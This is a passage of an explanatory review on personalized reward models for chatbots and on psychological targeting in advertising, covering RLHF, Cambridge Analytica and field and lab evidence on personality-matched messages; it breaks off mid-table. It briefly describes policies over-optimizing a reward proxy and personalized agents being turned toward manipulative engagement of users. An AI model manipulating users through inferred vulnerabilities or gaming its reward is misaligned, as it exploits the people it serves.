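# Personalized Reward Models and Psychological Targeting

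## What are personalized reward models and psychological targeting?

A personalized reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which AI responses a particular person will approve of. Developers build these models so that a chatbot can adapt its answers to each user, for example by giving one user short answers and another plenty of worked examples. Psychological targeting, which comes from advertising and political campaigning, is the practice of inferring people's psychological traits, usually from their online behavior, and choosing messages for them based on those traits.

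Personalized reward models and psychological targeting have mostly separate literatures and aims, but both start from records of what individuals like and end with text selected for one reader or one type of reader. This raises the question of whether a model built to predict what someone will approve of could also pick the message that changes what that person does. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), which trains personalized agents for shopping and travel planning, warns that a business could turn such agents toward manipulative engagement at the expense of users' long-term interests.

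### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Much of a chatbot's tone comes from a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practice the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and tells the user to rest. Neither reply is wrong, and nobody could write a general rule for which is better, but most people can quickly tell which one they would rather receive. RLHF uses these preferences as a training signal.

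Developers train reward models on comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They pay people to make these comparisons, and they also collect judgments from ordinary users by showing two responses side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. Approval here means a favorable judgment of a response. People may prefer a false response to the alternative, and a user who gives a thumbs up to advice about saving money may never save any.

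Next, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output one number: a score for the predicted approval of any response. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices with a formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted split is 50–50. If A leads by one point, the formula predicts that A will be chosen 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, which in practice pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The trained model can then score responses that no human has judged.

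The last step trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. With too much optimization, the policy drifts toward answers that score well but that people don't like.

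OpenAI made this recipe famous with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors and trained a reward model on comparisons covering about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a small language model trained with this reward model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The researchers noted that they had captured the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

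### What one shared score averages away

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score whoever is going to read it. That works when people agree, and often they don't. *Whose Gold?* (2026) draws on a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two screened experts, judging the same pair of responses, disagreed 50.1% of the time. (They used a five-point scale, so some of those disagreements may be about degree.)

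Part of this is noise, since people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who judged the same pairs in two sessions favored the same response 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. These numbers are rough because there were only 75 repeated comparisons, but they suggest that even an excellent model of one person would often mispredict that person's choices.

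The rest is real difference between people, which a shared model handles badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 60–40 split produces a score gap of about 0.4 points in favor of directness. Policy training can amplify that gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring responses. Suppose the policy starts out writing both styles equally often. At β = 1, it ends up writing 60% direct answers, which matches the population. At β = 5, it writes 88% direct answers, so the 40% who prefer caveats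 get them about 12% of the time.

With more than two candidate responses, the training amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. A response that almost everyone finds acceptable can therefore outrank one that some people love and others hate. Critics of Borda voting have long complained that it favors bland options, and Halpern and colleagues make the same complaint about chatbots.

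Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a problem more serious than blandness, using a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and vote down information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. After training, the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users barely notice, but the students who needed the money lose a great deal. The reward model never received the raters' incomes, so it could not attribute the disagreement to income. Developers also can't rely on a reward model's scores to detect when raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed.

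A personalized reward model also takes the user as an input, so its score for the same response depends on who will read it. The input is often a user vector, a list of numbers that represents that person's preferences. Gârbacea argues that this helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. It also gives a company a compact description of what each user responds to. Gârbacea concedes the danger of manipulation but replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is manipulation too, through homogenization. That stretches the word, because an answer written for the average reader may serve someone poorly but doesn't exploit anything about them. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) more usefully distinguishes remembering a user's preferred tone or format from inferring vulnerabilities or emotional dependencies to keep that user engaged.

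### Personality traits and tailored messages

Psychological targeting also needs a description of the person, which researchers usually take from the Big Five, a model that sums up personality in five broad traits. According to *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, the model grew out of studies of the words that languages have for describing people and statistical analyses of which questionnaire answers correlate. Psychologists use it more than any other framework, though not all accept it. The meanings and sample items below follow an Italian questionnaire used in *The Role of Peace Attitudes on Sustainable Behaviors*.

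| Trait | What a high score indicates | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | A need for variety, novelty and change | "I'm fascinated by novelties" |
| Conscientiousness | Strong purpose and high aspirations | "I always pursue the decisions I've made through to the end" |
| Extraversion | A liking for company and stimulation | "I am an active and vigorous person" |
| Agreeableness | Willingness to give way in a conflict | "I hold that there's something good in everyone" |
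| Neuroticism | A tendency toward sadness, guilt and hopelessness | "Usually I don't lose my calm" (agreement lowers the score) |

Each trait is a range between two extremes, so "extravert" is shorthand for someone toward one end of it.

An advertiser can use such information to choose the audience or to tailor the message. Choosing the audience is ordinary marketing. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* points out that motorcycle magazines carry few cosmetics ads and that toy commercials rarely run after children's bedtime. Tailoring the message means showing different people different pitches for the same product or candidate. When the pitch fits a trait of the recipient, this is called trait matching. For example, a travel company might advertise a city to people high in openness as somewhere they have never been, and to people low in openness as a place where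 everything will feel familiar.

Tailoring a message used to require a copywriter, but Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, gave ChatGPT a definition of openness and asked it to rephrase political ads for people high or low in the trait. The distinction between audience and message also matters when interpreting the evidence. If a targeted campaign sells more, the wording may have persuaded people, or the campaign may just have reached people who were more likely to buy.

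### Persuasion and manipulation

None of this is manipulative by definition. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. A dentist who shows a patient the cavity on an X-ray and explains what will happen without a filling is persuading the patient, who can look at the picture, ask another dentist, or decline. A salesman is manipulating a new mother if he senses that she is anxious about her competence and hints that only a careless parent would buy the cheaper car seat, though he knows that both seats passed the same safety tests.

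Tailoring a message to a person can help or exploit them. A teacher who uses football scores to explain fractions to a football fan is tailoring the lesson without exploiting the student. Matz and colleagues, whose 2017 paper *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* is central to the field, wrote that their own method could help people make better decisions and lead healthier lives, or covertly exploit weaknesses in their character.

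Other researchers put more weight on secrecy. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* objects to personality-matched messages that people receive without awareness or control. *Citizens Versus the Internet* adds that only the targeted audience sees a microtargeted political ad, so rivals and journalists have little chance to answer it. Secrecy makes manipulation easier to get away with, but it seems too broad as a test, because the football fan may not notice the teacher's choice of example either.

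### Cambridge Analytica

The public learned about psychological targeting through the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, who had also completed psychological tests, to predict personality, political views, sexual orientation and other private attributes. Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica, as Stanford Graduate School of Business notes. Aleksandr Kogan, another academic at Cambridge University, sold it data.

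About 300,000 people used Kogan's personality-quiz app on Facebook, but the app also collected data on their Facebook friends, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract with SCL Elections, the parent of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and eventually passed on data about roughly 30 million American voters. In 2018 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr published an interview with Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, who described the result as a tool of psychological warfare. The firm had claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

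Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent three years investigating, examining 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and 700 terabytes of data. It reported its findings in a closing letter to Parliament in October 2020. The firm had matched Kogan's personality predictions to voter files by name, date of birth and location, then used standard, freely available software to predict things like partisanship. The investigators saw no proprietary technology. The models had some success on the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate on anyone else. Staff doubted the predictions in internal messages, and the firm's claim of 5,000 data points looked exaggerated. The ICO also found that the firm took no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, although research papers, including the one by Simchon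 and colleagues, still say otherwise.

Byline Times (2020) rightly objected to news coverage that treated the ICO's letter as an exoneration, and stressed the letter's limited scope. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, and several senior figures refused interviews. More importantly, the investigation examined how a company handled data, which cannot show whether an ad changed anyone's vote. The affair proves that someone harvested and sold psychological profiles on a vast scale, but finding out whether such profiles work requires experiments.

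### How to read an effect size

The same result can look large or tiny depending on how experimenters report it. Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 people who see a generic message buy the product, compared with 30 of every 100,000 who see a message matched to their personality. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, so experimenters can truthfully report 50% more sales. The absolute effect, the difference between the rates, is 10 per 100,000. A company that reaches ten million people would make 1,000 extra sales, but the average viewer's chance of buying would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

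Many studies compare a message matched to people's traits with one written for people with the opposite trait. The mismatched message may put people off, in which case the difference between the two overstates what an advertiser would gain by switching from a generic ad to a matched one.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one that goes along with the other. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests that found a correlation of 0.17 between message matching and persuasion. Squared, that is only about 3%. But if half of a group received matched messages, and half of the whole group were persuaded, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that 58.5% were persuaded with matching and 41.5% without. Without the underlying rates, a correlation is a poor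 guide to how many people changed their minds.

Simchon and colleagues estimated that their small effect would mean 2,490 more people persuaded out of every 100,000, or about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate came from a simulation that counted a person as persuaded if they rated an ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. The study did not measure voting. A persuasiveness rating is a form of approval, which is also what a reward model predicts.

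A personalized reward model can become a tool of psychological targeting only if approval data yields a profile of the person, the profile leads to a better choice of message, and the message changes the person's behavior.

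## Have ads matched to personality changed behavior in the field?

The best-known evidence comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns that Matz and colleagues described in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. The campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people. Matched ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, but the detailed results are uneven. Facebook's software also chose who saw each ad, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the wording. Other trials have since assigned individuals to ads at random, but most tailored the ads to something other than personality.

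### How one Like stood in for a personality test

Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers needed to know which Likes go with which traits. They took their data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered users real psychological tests between 2007 and 2012 and encouraged them to share their profiles. For each of 65,536 Likes, the researchers averaged the personality scores of the American users who had liked it. The extraversion score of "Lady Gaga", for example, was the average extraversion of everyone in the sample who liked her.

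They then picked Likes from the two ends of the scale. For the first campaign they considered only Likes with at least 400 followers in the data and near-average scores on the other four traits, so that a Like chosen for extraversion would not also select for, say, neuroticism. "Making People Laugh" went on the extraverted list and "Stargate" on the introverted one. Facebook let advertisers combine Likes only with "or", so anyone with at least one Like from a list was in the audience.

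This is a crude measure. The Likes on the extraverted list averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but those on the introverted list averaged 0.20 below it, or about the 42nd percentile on a bell curve. The campaign's "introverts" were therefore only slightly more introverted than average. Matz and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, since fuller profiles should allow better matching. That is plausible, but it assumes that personality was the difference between the two audiences. Fans of a science fiction series probably differ from other people in many ways besides extraversion.

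### The beauty campaign

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 in the UK for seven days. Professional designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, varying the pictures and the language, and 38 women who judged the ads rated the extravert set as clearly more extraverted. The researchers aimed each set at both an extraverted and an introverted audience. The table gives the number of purchases, people reached and the resulting rate.

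| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 121 of 762,197 (159 per million) | 62 of 762,218 (81 per million) |
| Extraverts | 90 of 791,270 (114 per million) | 117 of 814,308 (144 per million) |

Together, the 1,576,505 people who saw matched ads made 238 purchases, or 151 per million. The 1,553,488 who saw mismatched ads made 152, or 98 per million. The first rate is 1.54 times the second, which is where the claim of 50% more purchases comes from. The difference is 53 purchases per million people, or one extra purchase for roughly every 18,800 who saw a matched ad instead of a mismatched one. Over the whole campaign, this comes to about 84 extra purchases.

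An advertiser might still care a good deal, since the paper's cost figures imply that the retailer paid about £8 in advertising for each sale from a matched ad and nearly £13 for each sale from a mismatched one. But the campaign had no generic ads to compare with the matched ones. The nearest substitute is the set for introverts, which produced 211 purchases among the 1,553,467 people who saw it across both audiences, or 136 per million. Matching added only 15 purchases per million to that, an improvement of 11%. This gain depends on extraverts' responses to the two sets, and chance alone would produce a difference like theirs about one time in ten.

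Matched and mismatched ads drew clicks at the same rate, 0.33% of the people reached, with 5,210 clicks on matched ads and 5,136 on mismatched ones. Clicks were far more common than purchases, so the study could have detected a difference of a few percent. The whole effect on purchases therefore comes from how often people bought after clicking, which was 4.6 times per hundred clicks on matched ads and 3.0 on mismatched ones. Matched ads may have attracted people who were readier to buy, or made the same people more inclined to buy. Facebook may also have shown the matched ads to readier buyers in the first place.

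### Two campaigns for games

The second campaign promoted a crossword app, with one ad for people high in openness and one for people low in it. It ran for twelve days, reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installs. This time, the click rate was higher with matched ads than with mismatched ones (1.52% versus 1.11%), and so was the install rate (0.66% versus 0.51%).

All of the gain in installs came from people low in openness. They installed the app 0.96% of the time after seeing the ad meant for them and 0.41% of the time after seeing the other one. Among people high in openness, the matched ad did slightly worse than the mismatched one (0.48% against 0.54%), a difference well within chance. The app's maker could therefore have shown everyone the ad meant for people low in openness, without profiling anybody or losing installs. The campaign is still evidence that the two audiences responded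 differently, because that ad's advantage was much larger among people low in openness, but this difference doesn't make matching worth the trouble.

The third campaign, for a bubble-shooting game, is the only one that compared a tailored ad with an ordinary one. The game's publisher already advertised to women over 35 in the United States who were fans of similar games, and this audience's Likes suggested that it was rather introverted. The researchers kept the publisher's picture but replaced its text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new text led to 784 installs among 209,480 people (0.37%), and the old one to 1,053 among 324,770 (0.32%). This is a relative gain of about 15%, or 500 more installs per million people.

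The fairest comparison in the paper also gave the smallest relative gain in purchases or installs. Only one audience saw the two texts, so the gentler one might have done better because it appeals to tired people of any temperament. The researchers report supplementary evidence that general appeal doesn't explain the whole difference, but this design can't separate general appeal from personality matching as well as the beauty campaign's crossed design could.

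### The letters to the journal

In a 2018 letter, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned users to ads. Matz's team had defined the audiences and written the ads, but Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each audience saw which ad, and it may have shown the matched ads to users who were more likely to buy.

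*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how this selection works at Meta, which owns Facebook. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads that target that user. The winner depends partly on each advertiser's bid and partly on how likely Meta predicts the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking or buying. Meta can therefore show two ads with the same target audience and the same budget to quite different people.

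Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues warn that platforms can skew an ad's audience based on its content alone, often without the advertiser's knowledge. They ran Facebook ads showing different faces and requested the same audience each time. Pictures of Black people still went disproportionately to Black users, and pictures of older people tended to go to older users. A lively makeup ad and a quiet one could easily reach different audiences in the same way.

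Rare outcomes make the problem worse. The beauty campaign's effect was a difference of 84 purchases among nearly 1.6 million people. Facebook's system could have produced that entire difference by showing the matched ads to 84 more women who were about to buy makeup anyway, and comparing the groups' average age or income would not reveal it.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought it unlikely that they explained this pattern of results. The pattern gives their view some support. If Facebook had found better customers for the introverted ads overall, those ads would have done better in both audiences. To produce the crossed result in the table, its system would have had to find better customers for the introverted ads among introverts and for the extraverted ads among extraverts. The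 flat click rates are also evidence against one version of the objection, since a system looking for likely clickers should have raised clicks too.

The ad delivery system is designed to find the people most receptive to each ad. It may well have found likely buyers for a quiet ad more easily among Stargate fans. In that case, the audiences really did differ in taste, and the system exaggerated the difference by selecting the people with the strongest preferences. The crossed design makes a purely artificial effect less likely, but it does not measure how large the real effect was.

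Matz and colleagues also adjusted their results for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. Such adjustments have a poor record in advertising. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) used 15 American ad experiments at Facebook, where random assignment revealed the ads' true effect, to test whether statistical methods could recover that effect from the behavior of people who had or hadn't seen the ads. The methods overestimated the ads' effectiveness, and in half of the studies the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three, an error that would be much larger than the beauty campaign's 54%.

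The objection seems to apply more to the crossword campaign than to the beauty campaign. The four cells of the beauty campaign reached similar numbers of people at similar cost. In the crossword campaign, the matched ad reached 18,210 people low in openness, while the mismatched ad reached only 8,926. Unequal budgets could explain this gap, but so could one of the ads repeatedly losing in the auction.

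Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman criticized the paper in a second letter later in 2018, and Matz and colleagues replied that their effects were robust. They had reported in the paper that the findings held under a different statistical model and after the adjustments for age. Such checks guard against a result that depends on one way of doing the calculation, but they can't identify who would have bought the makeup anyway, so the objection of Eckles and colleagues still stands. The campaigns measured the combined effect of the matched ads and Facebook's choice of viewers.

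### Why a platform's A/B test can have the same flaw

The A/B testing tools that platforms offer advertisers may not solve this problem. In an A/B test, the platform randomly divides users into groups and makes each group eligible for only one version of an ad. The groups are comparable, but the ad auction still runs inside each one, so the people who actually see each version may not be. Many researchers have nonetheless treated these tests as randomized experiments.

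Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, call this divergent delivery. In their example, a landscaping company tests an ad about sustainability against one about beautiful gardens. The platform may show the sustainability ad mostly to people who like the outdoors and the garden ad mostly to people who like home decor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sustainability ad persuades 2% of outdoors fans and 5% of decor fans, while the garden ad persuades 1% and 4%. If 80% of the people who see the sustainability ad are outdoors fans, it persuades 2.6% of its viewers overall. If 80% of the people who see the garden ad are decor fans, it persuades 3.4%. The company would conclude that the garden ad had won, although both groups respond better to the sustainability ad. In *The A-B Test Deception*, Braun and Schwartz show that such a reversal can occur without the advertiser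 being able to detect it.

Burtch and colleagues measured how common the underlying problem is. They had data that outside researchers never see, including the 72 numbers Meta uses to represent each user when it ranks ads. In 181,890 A/B tests from spring 2025, they compared the people who saw each version of an ad on these numbers and on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age and gender. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

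They did the same for 3,204 "Lift" tests, in which Meta withholds an ad from a random control group, and only 0.16% of the differences were that large. A Lift test avoids the problem because the auction runs identically for both groups, and Meta swaps in another ad for the control group only at the last moment. The test can therefore show whether a campaign increased sales among the people it reached. It is less useful for comparing a matched ad with a mismatched one, because that requires two Lift tests, whose audiences may differ.

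Giving both ads the same settings helps, but often not enough. Among A/B tests with the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding, 5% of the differences exceeded the threshold when the advertiser had asked Meta to make people aware of the product. The figure was 14% when the advertiser had asked for conversions, such as purchases, because this goal makes Meta's system more selective about who sees each ad. The higher rate is a problem for persuasion researchers, who usually want to measure purchases.

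To reduce this problem, Burtch and colleagues recommend that experimenters ask the platform for reach instead of purchases, show each person the ad about once, set by hand where it appears, and change nothing between the two versions except the ad itself. They found no statistically detectable imbalance in 20 past tests with settings this closely aligned. Only three of the original 181,890 tests qualified, so they had to search two years of records to find the rest. Several of the researchers work for Meta and own its stock, although the team also includes Brett Gordon, a co-author of the 2018 letter. They caution against treating even a carefully configured A/B test as definitive.

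The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Burtch and colleagues say that divergent delivery is intentional, because it tells advertisers how their ads will perform in normal use, and Braun and Schwartz advise advertisers with that goal to keep using the tools. An advertiser who only wants more sales on Facebook doesn't need to know whether the wording or the delivery produced them. But finding out whether a message works better because it fits the reader's personality requires separating the two, so a standard A/B test is weak evidence on that question.

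Researchers can also avoid leaving the assignment to the platform. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025), a guide by 31 researchers, mentions studies that assigned ads by geographical district, so that everyone in a district was eligible for the same treatment. Researchers can instead work with a website or app that delivers its own messages and can randomly assign them to individual users.

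### Trials that assigned individuals at random

In 2011, six years before the Facebook paper, the technology site CNET let researchers test matched ads on its visitors. *Morphing Banner Advertising*, by Urban and colleagues, reports a test of eight AT&T smartphone banners on 116,168 visitors. The researchers matched ads to cognitive style, meaning how people prefer to take in information and make decisions, which is a psychological trait but not one of the Big Five. In a preliminary study, 1,292 CNET users answered a questionnaire, and the researchers worked out which kinds of links impulsive or deliberative people, and analytic or holistic people, tended to click. The website then estimated each new visitor's style from at least five clicks. An algorithm chose banners for visitors in the test group based on their estimated style, while the control group saw random banners from the same pool.

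On pages about smartphones, the matched banners nearly doubled the share of visitors who clicked. On all other pages, which carried 87% of the banners, clicks fell slightly, though the drop was marginally significant at best. The researchers had expected something like this because they theorized that the quality of a message matters only to people who already care about the subject. Matching may well help when someone is shopping for a phone but have no effect when they are reading about televisions.

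Some of the increase probably had nothing to do with matching. The algorithm kept learning from clicks during the test, and for the wide banners at the top of the page it found that one design worked best for every cognitive style. Showing everyone that design would draw more clicks than showing random banners. For the square banners, the best design did vary by style. Deliberative, analytic visitors responded best to a banner with a detailed list of features, and impulsive, holistic visitors to one with a "get it now" link. The researchers could not connect any of these clicks to phone sales, and the beauty campaign showed that clicks and purchases can follow quite different patterns.

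The most encouraging result for personality matching itself comes from a field experiment with 6,056 low-income Americans who had less than $100 in savings. A nonprofit app encouraged its users to save $100 within a month, and those encouraged to save toward a goal that suited their Big Five personality were more likely to succeed. Saving $100 is much more demanding than clicking an ad, and most of these people presumably wanted to do it. However, the experiment matched the savings goal to personality, which is a bigger change than rewording an ad for the same product.

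Generative AI has made it cheap to tailor an ad to a single person, and recent trials have started to test such ads. Kapoor and Kumar (2025) worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products that advertises to its customers over WhatsApp. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2025), they randomly assigned 21,328 existing customers to three groups. The first received a video in which an AI-generated avatar spoke a script based on the customer's past purchases, the second received a personalized image with text, and the third received a generic video.

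The personalized videos raised the click rate by 6 to 9 percentage points over the alternatives. (The journal abstract gives the gains in percentage points, but a summary on MIT's website gives them as percentages. From a click rate of 10%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points would bring the rate to 16.5%, while a gain of 6.5% would bring it only to 10.65%.) The advantage was larger over the personalized images than over the generic videos, which means that the generic videos did better than the personalized images. The format evidently mattered as well as the tailoring. A customer's purchase history also shows what that person likes to buy, which is useful to a retailer whether or not it reveals anything about personality.

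In contrast, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran ads written by language models through Meta's ordinary delivery system. The models tailored the ads to demographic groups, again not to personality. Tailored ads did not consistently get more engagement than untailored ones, and some kinds of tailoring got less from certain groups. Tailored ads were generally cheaper to deliver, however, which suggests that Meta's system favored them even when users did not. The wording alone, with no targeting instructions, also shifted delivery toward the intended audience by up to 8%. El Fraihi and colleagues thus measured the confound that Eckles and colleagues had described in 2018.

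Nobody appears to have rerun the Facebook personality campaigns with individuals assigned at random, perhaps partly because of the cost. At purchase rates as low as the beauty retailer's, a trial would need about 700,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference. Many researchers have instead asked a few hundred people which of two ads they find more persuasive, which is much easier. El Fraihi and colleagues tried both approaches and found that survey ratings did not reliably predict how the ads performed in the field.

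## How much does matching a single message add in controlled experiments?

On average, a message matched to its reader persuades somewhat better than one that isn't. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with more than 206,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.20 between matching and persuasion. But matched messages have a smaller advantage over generic messages than over mismatched ones, and studies of AI-written messages have found mixed results on whether matching adds anything to a good generic message.

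### What the 702 experiments found

The review covers research on motivational matching, which means appealing to a person's goals, needs or values. For example, a charity might promise useful contacts to a volunteer who wants to meet people, and stress the benefits to society to a volunteer with altruistic goals. The research was published by the end of 2018, before language models could write such messages. Nearly two thirds of the experiments used students.

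Not all of these experiments resemble psychological targeting. Some matched the message to the product, for instance by praising the taste of chocolate but the nutritional value of granola bars. Others put participants into a particular frame of mind and then matched the message to it. Together, these two kinds averaged 0.22. Experiments that matched messages to characteristics of the person averaged 0.17, the figure Simchon and colleagues cited. The average was 0.17 when experimenters measured people's motives and 0.14 when they inferred them from something else, such as nationality, much as an advertiser infers personality from Facebook Likes. Chance could explain the difference between these two averages.

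The choice of comparison made a bigger difference:

| Matched message compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.30 |
| A mismatched message that the reviewers could not classify further | 0.28 |
| A message that neither fits nor conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.19 |
| A generic message | 0.17 |
| A message that mixes several appeals | 0.17 |
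| A weakly matched message | 0.16 |

If the groups are equal in size and half of all participants are persuaded, a correlation of 0.30 means a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups, and a correlation of 0.17 means a gap of 17 points. However, these averages come from different experiments on different topics, so Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues treat the pattern as preliminary.

Matching affected observed behavior (a correlation of 0.18) about as much as it affected attitudes toward the product or cause (0.21) and intentions (0.19). The behavior figure comes from 62 experiments with 36,539 participants, and observed behavior includes purchase data, hospital records and activity-sensor readings. This is good evidence that matching can do more than make a message more appealing. The correlation was only 0.08 for self-reported behavior, possibly because self-reports often cover weeks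 of exercise or smoking, whereas an observed behavior may be a single choice made minutes after reading. The review did find weaker effects on health and over longer periods.

The results also varied widely. The reviewers' 95% range for a new matching effect is −0.38 to 0.66, and if effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero. The reviewers expect about one effect in ten to be −0.20 or lower, meaning the matched message backfires about as strongly as the average one helps. So an advertiser can't assume that a particular matched message will work just because matching works on average.

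Averages like these can be too high if researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. The reviewers ran 152 tests for distortion from 11 possible sources, such as small samples and poor randomization. Thirty-two tests were statistically significant, of which 18 pointed to inflated effects and 14 to deflated ones. Journal articles also reported no larger effects overall than dissertations, which students usually have to submit whatever the result. Experiments that crossed two types of message with two types of reader were more concerning, because many of their results only just reached statistical significance, a pattern that selective reporting can produce.

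### The cost of a mismatched message

*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments that used neutral messages to find out how much of a matching effect comes from mismatched messages putting people off.

In the first, 689 Americans imagined visiting a recycling facility that was looking for volunteers. The description was favorable but mentioned some drawbacks. In the neutral version these were vague, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour. Each of the other six versions included a drawback that threatened one common motive for volunteering. In one, the supervisor might give volunteers inaccurate information, which threatened the wish to learn. In another, working with waste carried a stigma, which threatened the wish for social approval.

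On a seven-point scale, the average intention to volunteer was 4.9 after the neutral version. It was 4.0 when the drawback threatened a motive that mattered less to the reader, and 3.5 when it threatened one that mattered more. Part of the drop from 4.9 to 4.0 may reflect worse drawbacks, since few people want a supervisor who misinforms them. The drop from 4.0 to 3.5 is better evidence of a mismatch effect, because the same set of drawbacks lowered intentions more among readers who cared more about the threatened motive.

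The second experiment compared all three kinds of message. The researchers showed each of 1,101 Americans one of three ads for a fictional nonprofit that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal ad promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative ad promised neighborhood watch groups, and the neutral ad promised meetings with community leaders. The table shows attitudes toward the nonprofit for three kinds of reader, estimated from the published regression results and measured in standard deviations from the overall average.

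| Reader | Liberal ad | Neutral ad | Conservative ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 0.51 | 0.28 | −1.05 |
| Moderate | −0.01 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Strongly conservative | −0.52 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Among strong liberals, the matched ad scored 0.23 higher than the neutral ad, and the mismatched ad scored 1.33 lower. Among strong conservatives, the matched ad scored 0.36 higher and the mismatched ad 0.76 lower. The benefit of the matched ad therefore made up only about a seventh of the 1.56 gap between the two partisan ads among strong liberals, and about a third of the 1.12 gap among strong conservatives. An experimenter who tested only the partisan ads might have credited the whole gap to matching.

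The same regression implies that people one standard deviation to the left or right of the average liked the matched ad about as much as the neutral one. Moderates preferred the neutral ad to either of the others. Showing everyone the neutral ad would therefore have been a good choice for the nonprofit, unless it could reliably identify people with strong views.

These ads were openly political, and an introvert is unlikely to dislike a lively makeup ad as much as a liberal dislikes an explicitly conservative appeal. A mismatch therefore probably hurts persuasion less in most personality studies. But a study that compares only matched and mismatched messages, as the Facebook beauty campaign did, can't show how much less.

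### Four studies of AI-written messages

Once language models could write a different message for every reader, researchers tested whether this made the messages more persuasive. Two studies from 2024 reported gains from matching. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used AI to write ads and political appeals for people with different traits, and the study by Simchon and colleagues used AI to rephrase political ads. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no clear gain over generic messages, and neither did *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025).

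| Study | Participants | Model | Matched to | Outcome | Gain over a generic message |
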